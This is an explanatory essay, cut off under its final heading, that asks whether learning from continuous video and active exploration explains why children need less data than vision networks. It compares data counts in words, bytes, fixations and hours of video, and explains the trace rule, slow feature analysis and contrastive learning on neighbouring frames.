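# Do continuous video and active exploration explain why children learn from so little data?

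## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that works with images and video. Its main tool is the neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network to recognise a cup by supplying examples rather than writing rules. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right.

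The procedure needs many examples. Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *The BabyView dataset*, observe that image classifiers learned from millions of labelled pictures, while children learn to apply names to new visual concepts from far fewer labelled examples. There is a similar gap in language. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses an estimate that a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by age three, whereas language models routinely train on trillions. Psychologists therefore describe children as more data-efficient, meaning that they achieve more per unit of training data.

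One possible explanation for why children need less data than most vision networks is that their data arrive in a different form. A child learns from a stream of experience in its natural order, with each moment closely resembling the one before, and partly steers that stream by looking, reaching and crawling. Most vision networks learn from shuffled, unrelated pictures that somebody else collected.

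### How an image network learns

Training starts from a dataset. The best-known one in vision, ImageNet, holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each with a human-supplied label for what it shows. The training program takes a handful of photographs at a time, called a batch, and runs them through the network. A loss function turns the network's mistakes into a single number. Calculus then gives the gradient, which specifies how a small change in each weight would alter that number, and the program moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. With weights w, step size η and fᵢ for the loss on picture i, one gradient step on a batch of b pictures is

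w ← w − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇fᵢ(w)

With 256 photographs in a batch, the program goes through all of ImageNet once in 5,000 steps. One such pass is called an epoch, and the program shuffles the photographs before each one. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, from Dive into Deep Learning, cites a typical run of 90 epochs, which makes 450,000 steps.

Ideally, each step would follow the average gradient over the whole dataset, but calculating that average 450,000 times would take 5,000 times as much computation. A random batch gives an estimate that is right on average, with variance proportional to 1/b, where b is the batch size, provided that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This condition is called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", and shuffling the dataset is the practical way to approximate it.

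Consecutive video frames violate both parts of the condition. If all 256 frames show one kitchen, their average gradient points towards whatever helps with that kitchen. The errors in their gradients also fail to cancel. If the errors of any two examples in a batch of b have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (b − 1)ρ) times the variance for independent examples. At a correlation of one half, the average over 256 frames is about as noisy as the average over two independent pictures. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) found that continuous video produced strongly correlated gradients from one training step to the next, and that a network that trained well on shuffled data trained poorly on it.

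Shuffling therefore suits the method, but the order of the data may still carry information. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Their example is MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers evenly through the training and test sets. This made the two sets more alike, but it removed the evidence about which features of a digit stay the same from writer to writer.

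The other peculiarity of the ImageNet recipe is that it relies on labels. A person has to supply every one, and toddlers get rather few. Self-supervised learning does without them. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe its general form in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. A procedure makes both an input and a target from a piece of raw data, and the network learns to get from the input to the target. A masked autoencoder, for example, hides patches of a picture and learns to fill them in. Contrastive methods train the network to represent two crops of the same photograph, called a positive pair, alike and to represent other photographs differently. Two neighbouring video frames can also serve as a positive pair, which is one way to learn from video. But the usual self-supervised recipe still shuffles its training data. Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) remark in *I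 Have a Stream* that researchers often motivate these methods by how infants learn, yet train on diverse, shuffled batches, which infants never see.

### A cup in the hand

If a toddler turns a cup in her hands for a minute, a camera on her forehead running at 30 frames per second would record 1,800 pictures of it. The handle moves out of view and comes back, and the glaze darkens where her hand shades it. Even if nobody says "cup", the closeness of the frames in time is good evidence that they show one object, because cups do not turn into other objects within a thirtieth of a second. Theorists call the underlying principle slowness, meaning that what an object is changes more slowly than the pixels do. The toddler also causes the changes, so she feels her wrist twist as she sees the handle reappear. In *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), the psychologist Linda Smith and the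 computer scientist Michael Gasser argue that because the feel and the sight of a moving apple change together, each sense can train the other without a teacher.

A learner could instead be given a thousand photographs, each showing a different cup in a different room from a single angle. No photograph shows the back of its cup, and without labels nothing in the set directly indicates that an enamel mug and a paper cup belong together. But the photographs cover a thousand cups, while the toddler's 1,800 frames show only one. A learner that must recognise an unfamiliar cup across a café might well do better with the photographs, and it is not obvious in advance which collection a learner would learn more from per picture.

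### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a passive observer misses something is older than image datasets. The American psychologist James J. Gibson became interested in moving observers through his work on aviation in the 1940s. He came to reject the static retinal image as the starting point of vision and began instead from the optic array, the structured light that surrounds an observer. According to Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018) in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, by 1966 Gibson treated the senses as active systems, which include the eye, head and body movements that bring information within reach. His school, ecological psychology, held that this information is rich enough to guide action without the mind having to infer anything more.

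Computer vision arrived at a related view in the 1980s. In *Active Perception* (1988), Ruzena Bajcsy complained that most machine perception consisted of static analysis of "passively sampled data", and wrote, "We do not just see, we look." The developmental psychologist Eleanor Gibson, James Gibson's wife, wrote almost the same sentence. The research programme that followed, active vision, gave machines control of their own cameras. In *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016), Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos identify forerunners in a 1970 dissertation on a computer-controlled camera and a 1971 remark by Barrow and Popplestone that a machine might walk round an object or prod it. They acknowledge a debt to James Gibson but disagree with him about inference, because they treat perception as information processing.

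Most of this work concerned perception rather than learning. In one example from Bajcsy and colleagues, a robot making a Greek salad cannot find the knife, so it moves and sees the knife behind a bowl. But the robot already had a model of what knives look like, and nothing in the example suggests that moving would have let it learn that model from fewer pictures. *Active and Exploratory Perception*, a 1991 paper by Bajcsy and Campos, did extend the programme from active sensing through exploration to perceptual learning.

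Developmental psychologists made the full argument about learning. Smith and Gasser defend the embodiment hypothesis, on which intelligence emerges from an agent's physical interaction with its surroundings. They object to training sets that engineers fix at the start and sample at random. Babies, by contrast, explore, and they get correlated sights and sounds in an order that depends on how their bodies develop. Smith and Gasser cite an experiment in which Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the babies had to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side. Those who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening. The others failed, as nine-month-olds usually do, because they tried to reach straight through the wall.

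The successful babies had handled transparent objects, and they had also seen many more of them. The experiment therefore shows that relevant experience helps, but not whether the handling mattered. A third group that only watched a parent play with transparent buckets would have tested that.

### Four claims in one

The same trouble affects the general explanation, which bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately.

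- The gap claim: children reach a given level of visual ability with less data than networks do.
- The link claim: the information that two frames came from nearby moments, their temporal link, teaches a learner something that unrelated pictures do not.
- The order claim: receiving experience in its natural order is better than receiving the same experience shuffled.
- The control claim: a learner that chooses its own movements, gaze or actions learns more from a given amount of data than one that cannot.

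The gap claim states the fact to be explained, and the other three claims are possible explanations. If the gap is small, they have little to explain, though each might still be true. Even if the gap is large, all three might be false, and the cause might be something else, such as what evolution has built into the brain.

The link claim and the order claim are the easiest to confuse, because the word "video" covers both. *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) explains that ordinary video training cuts long recordings into short segments and shuffles them. A segment of a few seconds preserves the links, such as those between successive views of a cup as it turns. Shuffling destroys the longer sequence, in which the kitchen comes before the garden. If a network learns more from shuffled clips than from photographs, that is therefore evidence for the link claim, but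 it has no bearing on the order claim, because the network never received the clips in their natural order.

| What the learner receives | Temporal links | Natural order | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled photographs | no | no | no |
| Shuffled clips or frame pairs | yes | no | no |
| A recording, played in order | yes | yes | no |
| A child's own experience | yes | yes | yes |

The table lists what the data contain, but a learner may not use all of it. Martinović and colleagues fed frames to a standard masked autoencoder in their original order, but the network had to fill in each frame on its own and got no reward for using the links between successive frames. If such a network does poorly, that is evidence against the value of order for that learner, but it is little evidence about the value of the links.

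"Order" also covers two timescales. Over minutes, it means that neighbouring moments look alike, which is the kind of order involved in the problem of correlated gradients. Over months, it means that a baby's experiences change as it goes from only lying and looking to sitting and then crawling. Smith and Gasser mostly mean this second kind. Evidence about one timescale does not apply to the other without further argument.

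Control does not necessarily save data. Dupoux and colleagues favour machines that learn by acting, and point out that purely observational systems cannot decide what data to acquire next. But they concede that existing methods for learning by action are notoriously inefficient, and often need many interactions to master simple tasks.

### What a fair test holds fixed

To test whether one factor matters, an experimenter should change it and keep the others the same. The most important factors here are the amount of data, its diversity, the learner, the computation used for learning, and the final task. Almost all of them differ between a child and an ImageNet network.

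Whether children need "less data" depends on the unit, and a claim that doesn't specify the unit is too unclear to test. Twelve hours of video at 30 frames per second, roughly one long day of looking, contain about 1.3 million frames, nearly the number of photographs in ImageNet. A two-year-old has had hundreds of such days, but has received far fewer labels than ImageNet contains.

ImageNet, however, is more varied than everyday video. *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that ImageNet spreads its photographs evenly over 1,000 kinds of object. A day of video at home shows the same few rooms repeatedly. Matching video and photographs by number of frames therefore still leaves a large difference in variety. The cleanest remedy is to take the still images from the video itself.

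The learners and the computation differ too. A child's brain has been shaped by evolution, while a network usually starts from random weights. The network in the 90-epoch run processes 115 million pictures, of which only 1.28 million are distinct. The tasks also have little in common. The network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including dog breeds, and toddlers aren't asked to do that.

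Small changes to the learner can make even a careful comparison misleading. Carreira and colleagues trained their method on a video stream in order and a standard method on the same stream shuffled, and report that the two perform equally well on new video. Using the same footage for both is a strength, but their method also uses a different optimiser and different preliminary training, which was on shuffled video. The comparison shows that a well-designed learner can cope with ordered video, but not that order is harmless, let alone helpful.

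Better tests exist for each of the four claims. To test the order claim, Martinović and colleagues train the same kind of network on the same video of a twelve-hour walk through London, once in order and once shuffled. The link claim needs a similar test that keeps the frames the same and changes only whether the network is given information about which frames were neighbours.

The gap claim is harder to test because nobody can raise a child on a network's training data. Researchers can instead train a network on something like a child's input, using egocentric video, which is recorded by a head-mounted camera and shows roughly what the wearer faces. Networks trained on such footage do worse than those trained on curated datasets, and Long and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is due to the quality and quantity of the recordings or the difficulty of learning from everyday input. *Baby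 Scale* (2026), a study of language models trained on individual children's input, similarly says the gap in language probably has many causes, including the model's architecture, its training and the data. Another approach is to give children and networks the same task. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) had both learn new categories while varying how many of the trials came with labels. This makes the labels they receive much more comparable, though the children already had years of visual experience before the first trial.

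The classic test of the control claim is the yoked design, in which a passive learner receives exactly the observations that an active learner produced. A well-known experiment with pairs of kittens used this design. Because both learners get the same data, any advantage the active learner still has must come from something about acting or choosing for itself. But the design also hides any benefit of choosing better data. If the active learner seeks out unusually informative views, the passive learner gets them too, and the two may perform equally well. Measuring the value of those choices requires comparing two identical passive learners, one that studies views an explorer chose and one that studies views chosen at random.

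## How much data does a child actually receive?

The claim that children learn from much less data than AI models usually rests on counts of words or labelled pictures. Yann LeCun, who developed an influential early kind of vision network in the 1980s and later led AI research at Meta, prefers to count bytes. By that measure, a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data as the largest language model. If bytes are the right measure, there is a much smaller gap for continuous video and active exploration to explain.

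### LeCun's byte count

LeCun estimates that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four, which is 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds. Suppose that the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain, carry 2 megabytes a second. The total is then

5.76 × 10⁷ seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* covers a 2026 conference in Paris where LeCun estimated that all the text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A person would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

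LeCun's figures have changed over time. In 2024 he assumed 20 megabytes a second and got 10¹⁵ bytes for the child, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He put the text at 2 × 10¹³ bytes (10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, at two bytes each), so the child received 50 times as much data. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a different estimate, in which the optic nerve carries one megabyte a second, "give or take".

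Most of the difference between the estimates comes from how often each fibre in the optic nerve is assumed to fire. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the number of fibres at about a million per eye. Strong stimuli can make each fibre fire 50 impulses a second, and each impulse carries about 2 bits. That gives at most 100 megabits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both eyes, which is close to LeCun's 2024 figure. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a post that checks some of the calculations, cites a lower estimate of 8.75 megabits a second per eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for both. At 2 bits per impulse, this means each fibre fires four or five times a second. The lower estimate is probably the better guide to everyday vision.

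### What the bytes contain

This method multiplies waking time by the optic nerve's capacity, regardless of how much data the nerve actually carried or how much of it was new. It therefore counts 7.2 gigabytes for a baby who lies awake for an hour looking at a white ceiling. That is as many bytes as the text of 10,000 novels, though there is almost nothing to learn from the view.

Text is redundant too, so a fair comparison would discount both text and vision. Zheng and Meister cite a classic estimate that English contains about 1 bit of information per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Computers usually store a character in 8 bits, so ideal compression would shrink LeCun's text data about eightfold. Everyday visual data should shrink much more, since one moment in a kitchen looks much like the next, but how much more depends on which details need to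 be kept.

The estimate also depends on where in the visual system the data is measured. The 6 million cones in each eye, the cells that respond to coloured light, can together transmit 1.6 gigabits a second, and the retina compresses this at least tenfold before the signal leaves the eye. Measuring at the cones would put the four-year-old's total at about 2 × 10¹⁶ bytes.

At the other extreme, Zheng and Meister count only the information that affects what people do, and find a rate of about 10 bits a second across many activities. An expert typist produces ten characters a second at 1 bit each. A champion who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded has taken in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old has taken in a total of 72 megabytes.

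However, that number is a poor measure of training data. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In typing, that includes which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. But a learner can also store details that don't affect what it does at the time.

Zheng and Meister reply to this objection that unconscious visual learning extracts very little information. They cite experiments in which kittens raised among vertical stripes saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180, and their brains partly reorganised to match. Even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, they acquired only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Other statistics of natural scenes also take just a few bits to describe, and because they are much the same across the visual field, the brain doesn't need to learn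 them separately for each part.

This works for the orientation of lines, which is about the simplest thing a visual system could learn. Telling cups from bowls at any angle surely takes more than a few bits. Zheng and Meister add that nobody has a convincing proposal for how unnoticed stimuli could shape the brain at a higher rate. Self-supervised learning at least shows that such learning is possible, since networks learn a great deal about objects from unlabelled pictures without performing any task that a person would recognise. It doesn't show whether brains learn in a similar way.

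### Counting looks

Pictures may be a better unit than bytes. The eyes jump from point to point and rest briefly on each. Each rest, called a fixation, is a child's closest equivalent to a single photograph. At three fixations a second, a four-year-old has made about 170 million of them.

If each fixation counts as one picture, a baby sees as many pictures in about eleven days as ImageNet contains, and by age four has seen 135 times as many. By that count, a child does not learn to see from fewer pictures than a network trained on ImageNet.

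Newer networks, though, train on far more images than ImageNet contains. The self-supervised network introduced in *DINOv2* (2023) learned from 142 million images, close to the four-year-old's total fixations. To train its successor, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues selected 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion on Instagram (*DINOv3*, 2025). That is ten times the child's total. The main phase of training took a million steps of 4,096 images each, or about 4.1 billion views. Stored as uncompressed squares of 256 by 256 pixels, the selected images would fill about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly three times what the optic nerves deliver by age four at 2 megabytes a second.

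Siméoni and colleagues selected the images by using software to group similar ones and then sampling the groups evenly, so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones. They also added images that resembled those in existing research datasets. In a shorter trial, a network trained on the unselected pool scored 70.1% on a test of recognising plant and animal species, while one trained for equally long on the final mixture scored 87.0%. A toddler's 170 million fixations are not balanced in this way, and many of them must be near-repeats.

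Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tried to allow for this repetition. They estimated that a five-year-old has made about 254 million fixations. Because the view often barely changes between fixations, they considered one new image every one to eight seconds plausible, which gives 10.6 to 84.8 million images. Their figures imply nearly 15 waking hours a day, while LeCun's imply 11, so even waking time is uncertain by a third.

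They then compared 146 children aged 4 to 15 with nine adults and five networks. Each viewer saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, such as dog, chair or bottle. Most of the children saw pictures that the researchers had distorted or speckled with noise. Two of the networks had trained only on ImageNet, one for 74 passes and the other for 90, or 95 and 115 million views. By the higher estimates, the four-to-six-year-olds had seen about as much, yet the networks were 15 to 30% less robust to the distortions. The network that came closest to the 13-to-15-year-olds had trained on 7.2 billion views, while the teenagers had made about 779 million fixations in their lives.

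BiT-M, a network trained on 14 million distinct images, did about as well as six- or seven-year-olds, who had seen a similar number of distinct images by one of the estimates. It had used more data than the children only when Huber and colleagues counted repeated views, because it had gone through its images 30 times. BiT-M also had a label for every image, which no child gets. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a gap in views, and a very large gap in labels, than of a gap in distinct images.

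Children and networks can also get similar scores but learn differently. Huber and colleagues showed them pictures that combined, for example, the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the youngest children's answers that matched either the shape or the skin, 88% matched the shape, compared with at most 57% for any network.

### How much video would a network need?

These comparisons are between a child's visual input and collections of photographs. Psychologists ask instead how much a network could learn from the kind of data a child receives. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, Orhan (2021) assembled 1,301 hours of video, about half from head-mounted cameras and half from films. He trained networks without labels on the full set and on a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of it.

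Each network was then given 13 labelled photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same number given to the two people whose scores set the human standard. Orhan defined human-level accuracy as naming the right category within five guesses 90% of the time. The networks trained on all the video reached 43 to 44%.

Each tenfold increase in hours of video raised accuracy by about the same amount, around seven percentage points for one training method and fewer than five for the other. If these trends continued, reaching 90% accuracy would take 900,000 years of video with the first method and 1.4 billion years with the second.

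When a line is this shallow, a small change in the set-up moves its end point a lot. With twice as many labelled photographs, the estimates fell to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. When Orhan used the labels for all of ImageNet to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that runs on a frozen network's features, the estimates fell to 3.9 years and 1,000 years. The million-year figure is therefore due at least as much to the shortage of labels as to the shortage of video.

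The method with the lower estimates learned to identify which five-minute episode a frame came from, while the other treated frames as unrelated pictures. This is not clear support for the link claim, because the first method also used a network more than three times as large, and the two scored about the same when trained on all the video. The first method's line was steeper mainly because it did worse when video was scarce.

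Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, arrived at a radically smaller number: 20,000 hours. He now had 4,971 hours of video, and he varied the size of the network and the resolution of the frames along with the amount of data. After training 78 masked autoencoders, he fitted their accuracy with the formula

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

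where n is the amount of video, d the number of weights, r the number of pixels in a frame, and the a's and b's are constants chosen to fit the results. Because the three terms multiply, a larger network with sharper input gains more from each extra hour of video. Orhan's largest network had 633 million weights. Quadrupling its size, its video and its pixels together gives 2.5 billion weights, 20,000 hours and frames of 952 by 952 pixels, for which the formula predicts 93.6%.

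The two papers do not contradict each other. With the smallest network and the lowest resolution, the 2023 results still imply between 1 million and 100 million years. The 2021 result was largely due to the use of small networks and low-resolution images, rather than to learning from video in general.

The new figure is still a projection. The best network Orhan trained reached 71.4%, and the prediction of 93.6% assumes the larger supply of labels. With only 13 labels per category, the prediction is 83.5%. For distorted pictures, the formula requires 14 years of video and 15.8 billion weights. The formula also has no upper limit, so with enough data it would predict an accuracy above 100%, and its predictions near the top of the scale warrant some caution.

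Network size is no longer much of an obstacle, since DINOv3 has 6.7 billion weights. Suitable video is harder to find. The children's recordings that Long and colleagues used totaled far less than 20,000 hours, so the weak results of networks trained on them do not refute the projection.

If the projection is right, the gap in hours nearly disappears. A child who is awake 11 hours a day takes five years to reach 20,000 hours. Orhan gives 2.3 years for the same total, which counts all 24 hours of each day. The human standard also came from adults, and few five-year-olds could meet it.

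### Growing up without sight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, objects to accounts of human intelligence that centre on the volume of sensory data. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reach the brain. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, become about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly depend on the missing sense. If the volume of data explained human intelligence, they should be far behind.

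LeCun's reply, which Brodsky reports in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that blind children get the data through touch. In the 2024 interview, he said touch has a bandwidth similar to that of vision. This contradicts Byrnes's 99%. It also has the same weakness as the original count, because bandwidth is only a capacity, and a child whose fingers rest on a blanket for an hour does not learn much from touching it.

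Zheng and Meister's low figure suggests another reply. If people use only about 10 bits a second, a blind child's other senses can supply them, and speech is well suited to doing so. For blind users, Zheng and Meister recommend devices that describe a scene aloud rather than implants that send raw images into the eye. A blind child also grows up among people who talk about what they see, and evolution may have built in some of what the child doesn't learn from them.

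Byrnes's argument seriously weakens the idea that general intelligence requires 10¹⁴ bytes of vision. It is less relevant to the gap claim, which is about learning to see. People who have never had sight cannot recognise a cup by looking at it, so their abilities are not evidence of how much visual experience that skill requires.

### Where the child is efficient

The gap between children and language models is largest when data is counted in words. *AI Learning Efficiency* estimates that a child hears 105 million words in four years, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. LeCun's 2024 figure for a language model's training data was about 100,000 times larger.

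| Unit | A child by age four | A network |
|---|---|---|
| Words | at most 105 million | 10 trillion tokens (language model, 2024) |
| Bytes | about 10¹⁴ at the optic nerves | 3 × 10¹⁴ (DINOv3's selected images) |
| Pictures | 170 million fixations | 1.28 million (ImageNet); 1,689 million (DINOv3) |
| Hours of video | 16,000 | 20,000 (Orhan's projection) |

Children learn from far fewer words and labels than networks do, and no dispute about method could close that gap. They are not more efficient in raw bytes, because they receive about as many as the largest networks. They use far more images than a network trained on ImageNet, but far fewer than the networks that rival their robustness. Whether they are more efficient in hours of video depends on whether Orhan's projection holds.

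Children probably also learn from very little data when it is measured by the number of different objects they see. Huber and colleagues cite head-camera studies in which toddlers saw only a few examples of each category, but saw them very often. A toddler may know three or four cups and have looked at each thousands of times. Any explanation of the gap has to account for how seeing a few cups so often could prepare a child to recognise a new one.

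## What can a learner extract from consecutive frames but not from unrelated pictures?

A toddler looks at the same three cups many times, mostly in long unbroken runs. Unlike unrelated pictures, these runs provide evidence about which images show the same thing, which parts of a scene belong together, how far away each part is, and what tends to happen next.

### The trace rule

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in a small region of the visual field. Moving the edge stimulates different receptors in the eye, so each complex cell must respond the same way to many different inputs. Foldiak (1991), in *Learning invariance from transformation sequences*, proposed a rule that could let a network learn to do this from moving patterns.

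The rule modifies an older idea, Hebb's rule, on which the connection between two cells grows when both are active at once. In Foldiak's version, the connection grows when the input cell is active and the output cell has been active recently. A running average called the trace keeps a record of that recent activity. Zhang, Rolls and Feng (2026), in *Invariant visual object and face learning in the ventral cortical visual pathway*, use this form of the rule in a model of the visual cortex:

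ȳ(t) = (1 − η) · y(t) + η · ȳ(t − 1)

Δwⱼ = α · ȳ(t) · xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ is the activity of input cell j, y is the activity of the output cell, ȳ is its trace, wⱼ is the strength of the connection, α is the learning rate, and η sets how long the trace lasts. When η = 0, the trace has no memory and the rule reduces to Hebb's.

Suppose an output cell responds to a cup on the left but not on the right, and η is 0.8, a typical value. The cup stays on the left for five time steps, which raises the trace from 0 to 0.67. When the cup moves to the right, the output cell stops responding, but its trace is still 0.54, so the connection from the input cell that detects the cup on the right grows by 0.54α. Under Hebb's rule, that connection would not have grown. After enough such moves, the output cell responds to the cup on either side.

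Zhang and colleagues train the model on every view of one object, in random order, before going on to the next. The rule therefore depends on views being close together in time, but not on their exact sequence.

Closeness in time is sometimes misleading, because consecutive frames can show different objects, as when a toddler looks from a cup to a cat. *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition with a temporal association rule* (Isik, Leibo and Poggio, 2012) tested how much such errors matter. A model learned to recognise faces and cars in different positions using a modified trace rule, with faces and cars randomly swapped in the training sequences. Swapping each image with a probability of one in eight had a negligible effect. Even at one in two, the model still performed reasonably well if it had enough cells, probably because many cells learned overlapping things but made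 different errors.

### Slow feature analysis

Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow feature analysis*, turned slowness into an explicit optimisation problem. The input x(t) is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel at time t. The learner looks for functions g₁, g₂ and so on, each of which converts the current input into a single number, yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(x(t)). It chooses them to minimise

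Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨ẏⱼ²⟩

where ẏⱼ is the rate at which the feature changes and the angle brackets mean an average over time. The features must also meet three constraints:

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every earlier feature i (decorrelation)

Without constraints, the best feature would always equal zero, which never changes and carries no information. Unit variance rules that out. It also stops the learner from making a feature slower just by shrinking it, since halving a feature divides its Δ by four. The zero-mean constraint is needed because a feature that always equals 1 also satisfies ⟨y²⟩ = 1. Decorrelation prevents the second feature from being a copy of the first. The result is a ranked list in which each feature is the slowest one uncorrelated with all those above it.

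A further restriction is that each function may use only the current input. Sprekeler, Michaelis and Wiskott (2007) explain in *Slowness* that a learner could otherwise make any signal slow by averaging it over time, without finding anything slow in the scene. The trace rule does average over time, but only to decide how to change the connections. Sprekeler and colleagues show that the two methods have very similar objectives and differ mainly in how heavily they weight signals that change at different speeds.

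### A worked example

Imagine a camera that takes one frame a second. It sees a mug for four seconds and then a bowl for four seconds, and whichever object is present jumps between left and right every second. Then the cycle repeats. The learner has four detectors, one for each combination of object and position, and can build features by adding up their outputs with different weights. Three of the possible features are:

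| Feature | Values in frames 1 to 8 | Changes per cycle | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: mug (+) or bowl (−) | + + + + − − − − | 2 | 1 |
| Position: left (+) or right (−) | + − + − + − + − | 8 | 4 |
| Mug on left or bowl on right (+), otherwise (−) | + − + − − + − + | 6 | 3 |

Each plus stands for +1 and each minus for −1, so all three features have zero mean and unit variance, and no two are correlated. Each sign change is a difference of 2, or 4 when squared. Identity changes sign twice in the eight-step cycle, including the step back to the start, so its Δ is (2 × 4)/8 = 1. Position changes sign at every step, so its Δ is 4.

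The learner selects identity because it has the lowest Δ. Every other feature that the learner could build from the four detectors is a mixture of these three, and its Δ is a weighted average of 1, 3 and 4. A single detector, such as the one for a mug on the left, has a Δ of about 2.7 after rescaling. The learner has found the distinction between mugs and bowls without labels.

If the eight frames are shuffled, any two neighbours differ in identity with probability 4/7, and in position with the same probability. All three features then have an expected Δ of 16/7, or about 2.3, so slowness no longer favours identity. But if the learner receives pairs of frames that were neighbours in the original sequence, shuffling the pairs doesn't change Δ, which depends only on the differences within each pair. In the terms of the four claims, slow feature analysis uses temporal links but not order.

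A learner that extracts slowly changing features will pick up an object's identity only when identity changes slowly, as it did in this example. If the toddler instead looks along a shelf of different cups, resting her gaze on each in turn, the cup's identity changes while its position in her view stays the same. Over a morning at home, the slowest feature may be the daylight or which room she is in.

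### From a few objects to new ones

Wiskott and Sejnowski tried their method on a simple model of the visual system, an eight-layer network with a one-dimensional retina of 65 sensors. Strips of random grey values slid across the retina. After training on only 10 or 20 strips, the network could recognise new strips in different positions. With other training sequences it learned to ignore changes in size, rotation or contrast and, less successfully, lighting. Its performance fell when it had to learn to ignore several of these changes at once.

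A result like this could explain how a toddler learns so much from three cups, since the network saw few objects in many views and then coped with new ones. But this is an easy case, because all strips slide in the same way and a network can learn about sliding from any of them. Isik and colleagues contrast this with rotation in depth, where the object's three-dimensional shape determines what comes into view. Knowing how faces look when they turn helps to predict how a new face will look, but doesn't help with a car. By the same reasoning, three cups could teach a child a lot about a fourth cup but little about an umbrella.

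A learner can find some slowly changing features without real video. Berkes and Wiskott (2003), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, made their image sequences by sliding, rotating and zooming a small window over 36 photographs. Of the 100 slowest features, 98 responded to edges but were largely insensitive to their exact position, as complex cells are. Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014), in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, replaced pictures with simulations of the waves of spontaneous activity that spread across the retina in many mammals before they can see. In one run, 45 of the 50 slowest features met a standard physiological criterion for complex cells. If real brains learn from these waves in the same way, a baby needs no visual experience to learn its first slow features. Evidence for the value of continuous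 video would then have to come from harder tasks, such as recognising a cup from behind.

### Neighbouring frames as a positive pair

Current networks usually learn slowness through a contrastive loss. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, adapted a method called MoCoV3, which normally learns from two altered copies of the same photograph. They replaced the two copies with two frames from the same egocentric video, x at time t and x at a nearby time t′. The network converts the first frame into a list of numbers, q(t), and a slowly updated copy of the network converts the second into another list, k(t′). The loss for this pair is

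L = −log [ exp(sim(q(t), k(t′))/τ) / Σᵢ exp(sim(q(t), kᵢ)/τ) ]

The function sim measures how similar two lists are, from −1 if they point in opposite directions to 1 if they point in the same direction. The sum in the denominator runs over the second frames of all the pairs in the batch, including the correct one. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

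The numerator rewards slowness, and the denominator, like the constraints in slow feature analysis, keeps the network from giving the same output for every frame. Constant output would be perfectly slow, but the network could not tell the neighbour from the other candidates. With 256 candidates, its loss would be log 256, or about 5.5, while a network that reliably picks out the neighbour can get close to zero.

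What a learner can extract depends largely on how far apart the two frames are. If the gap is a thirtieth of a second, their pixels nearly match and the network has little to learn. Schaumlöffel and colleagues allowed gaps of up to one second for one type of network and up to three seconds for another. They also cropped each frame around the point where the camera wearer was looking, or around a gaze-prediction model's estimate of that point. People move their eyes about three times a second, so two crops taken three seconds apart often show different objects.

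A knife may therefore form a positive pair with a chopping board. This is the same kind of error as the swapped faces and cars when a network is learning to tell objects apart, but it may help the network learn how objects relate. Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that scanning several objects in one place could teach a learner that knives belong in kitchens. The same loss can teach a network about identity or context, depending on the gap and on how the eyes move.

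### What time adds to edited photographs

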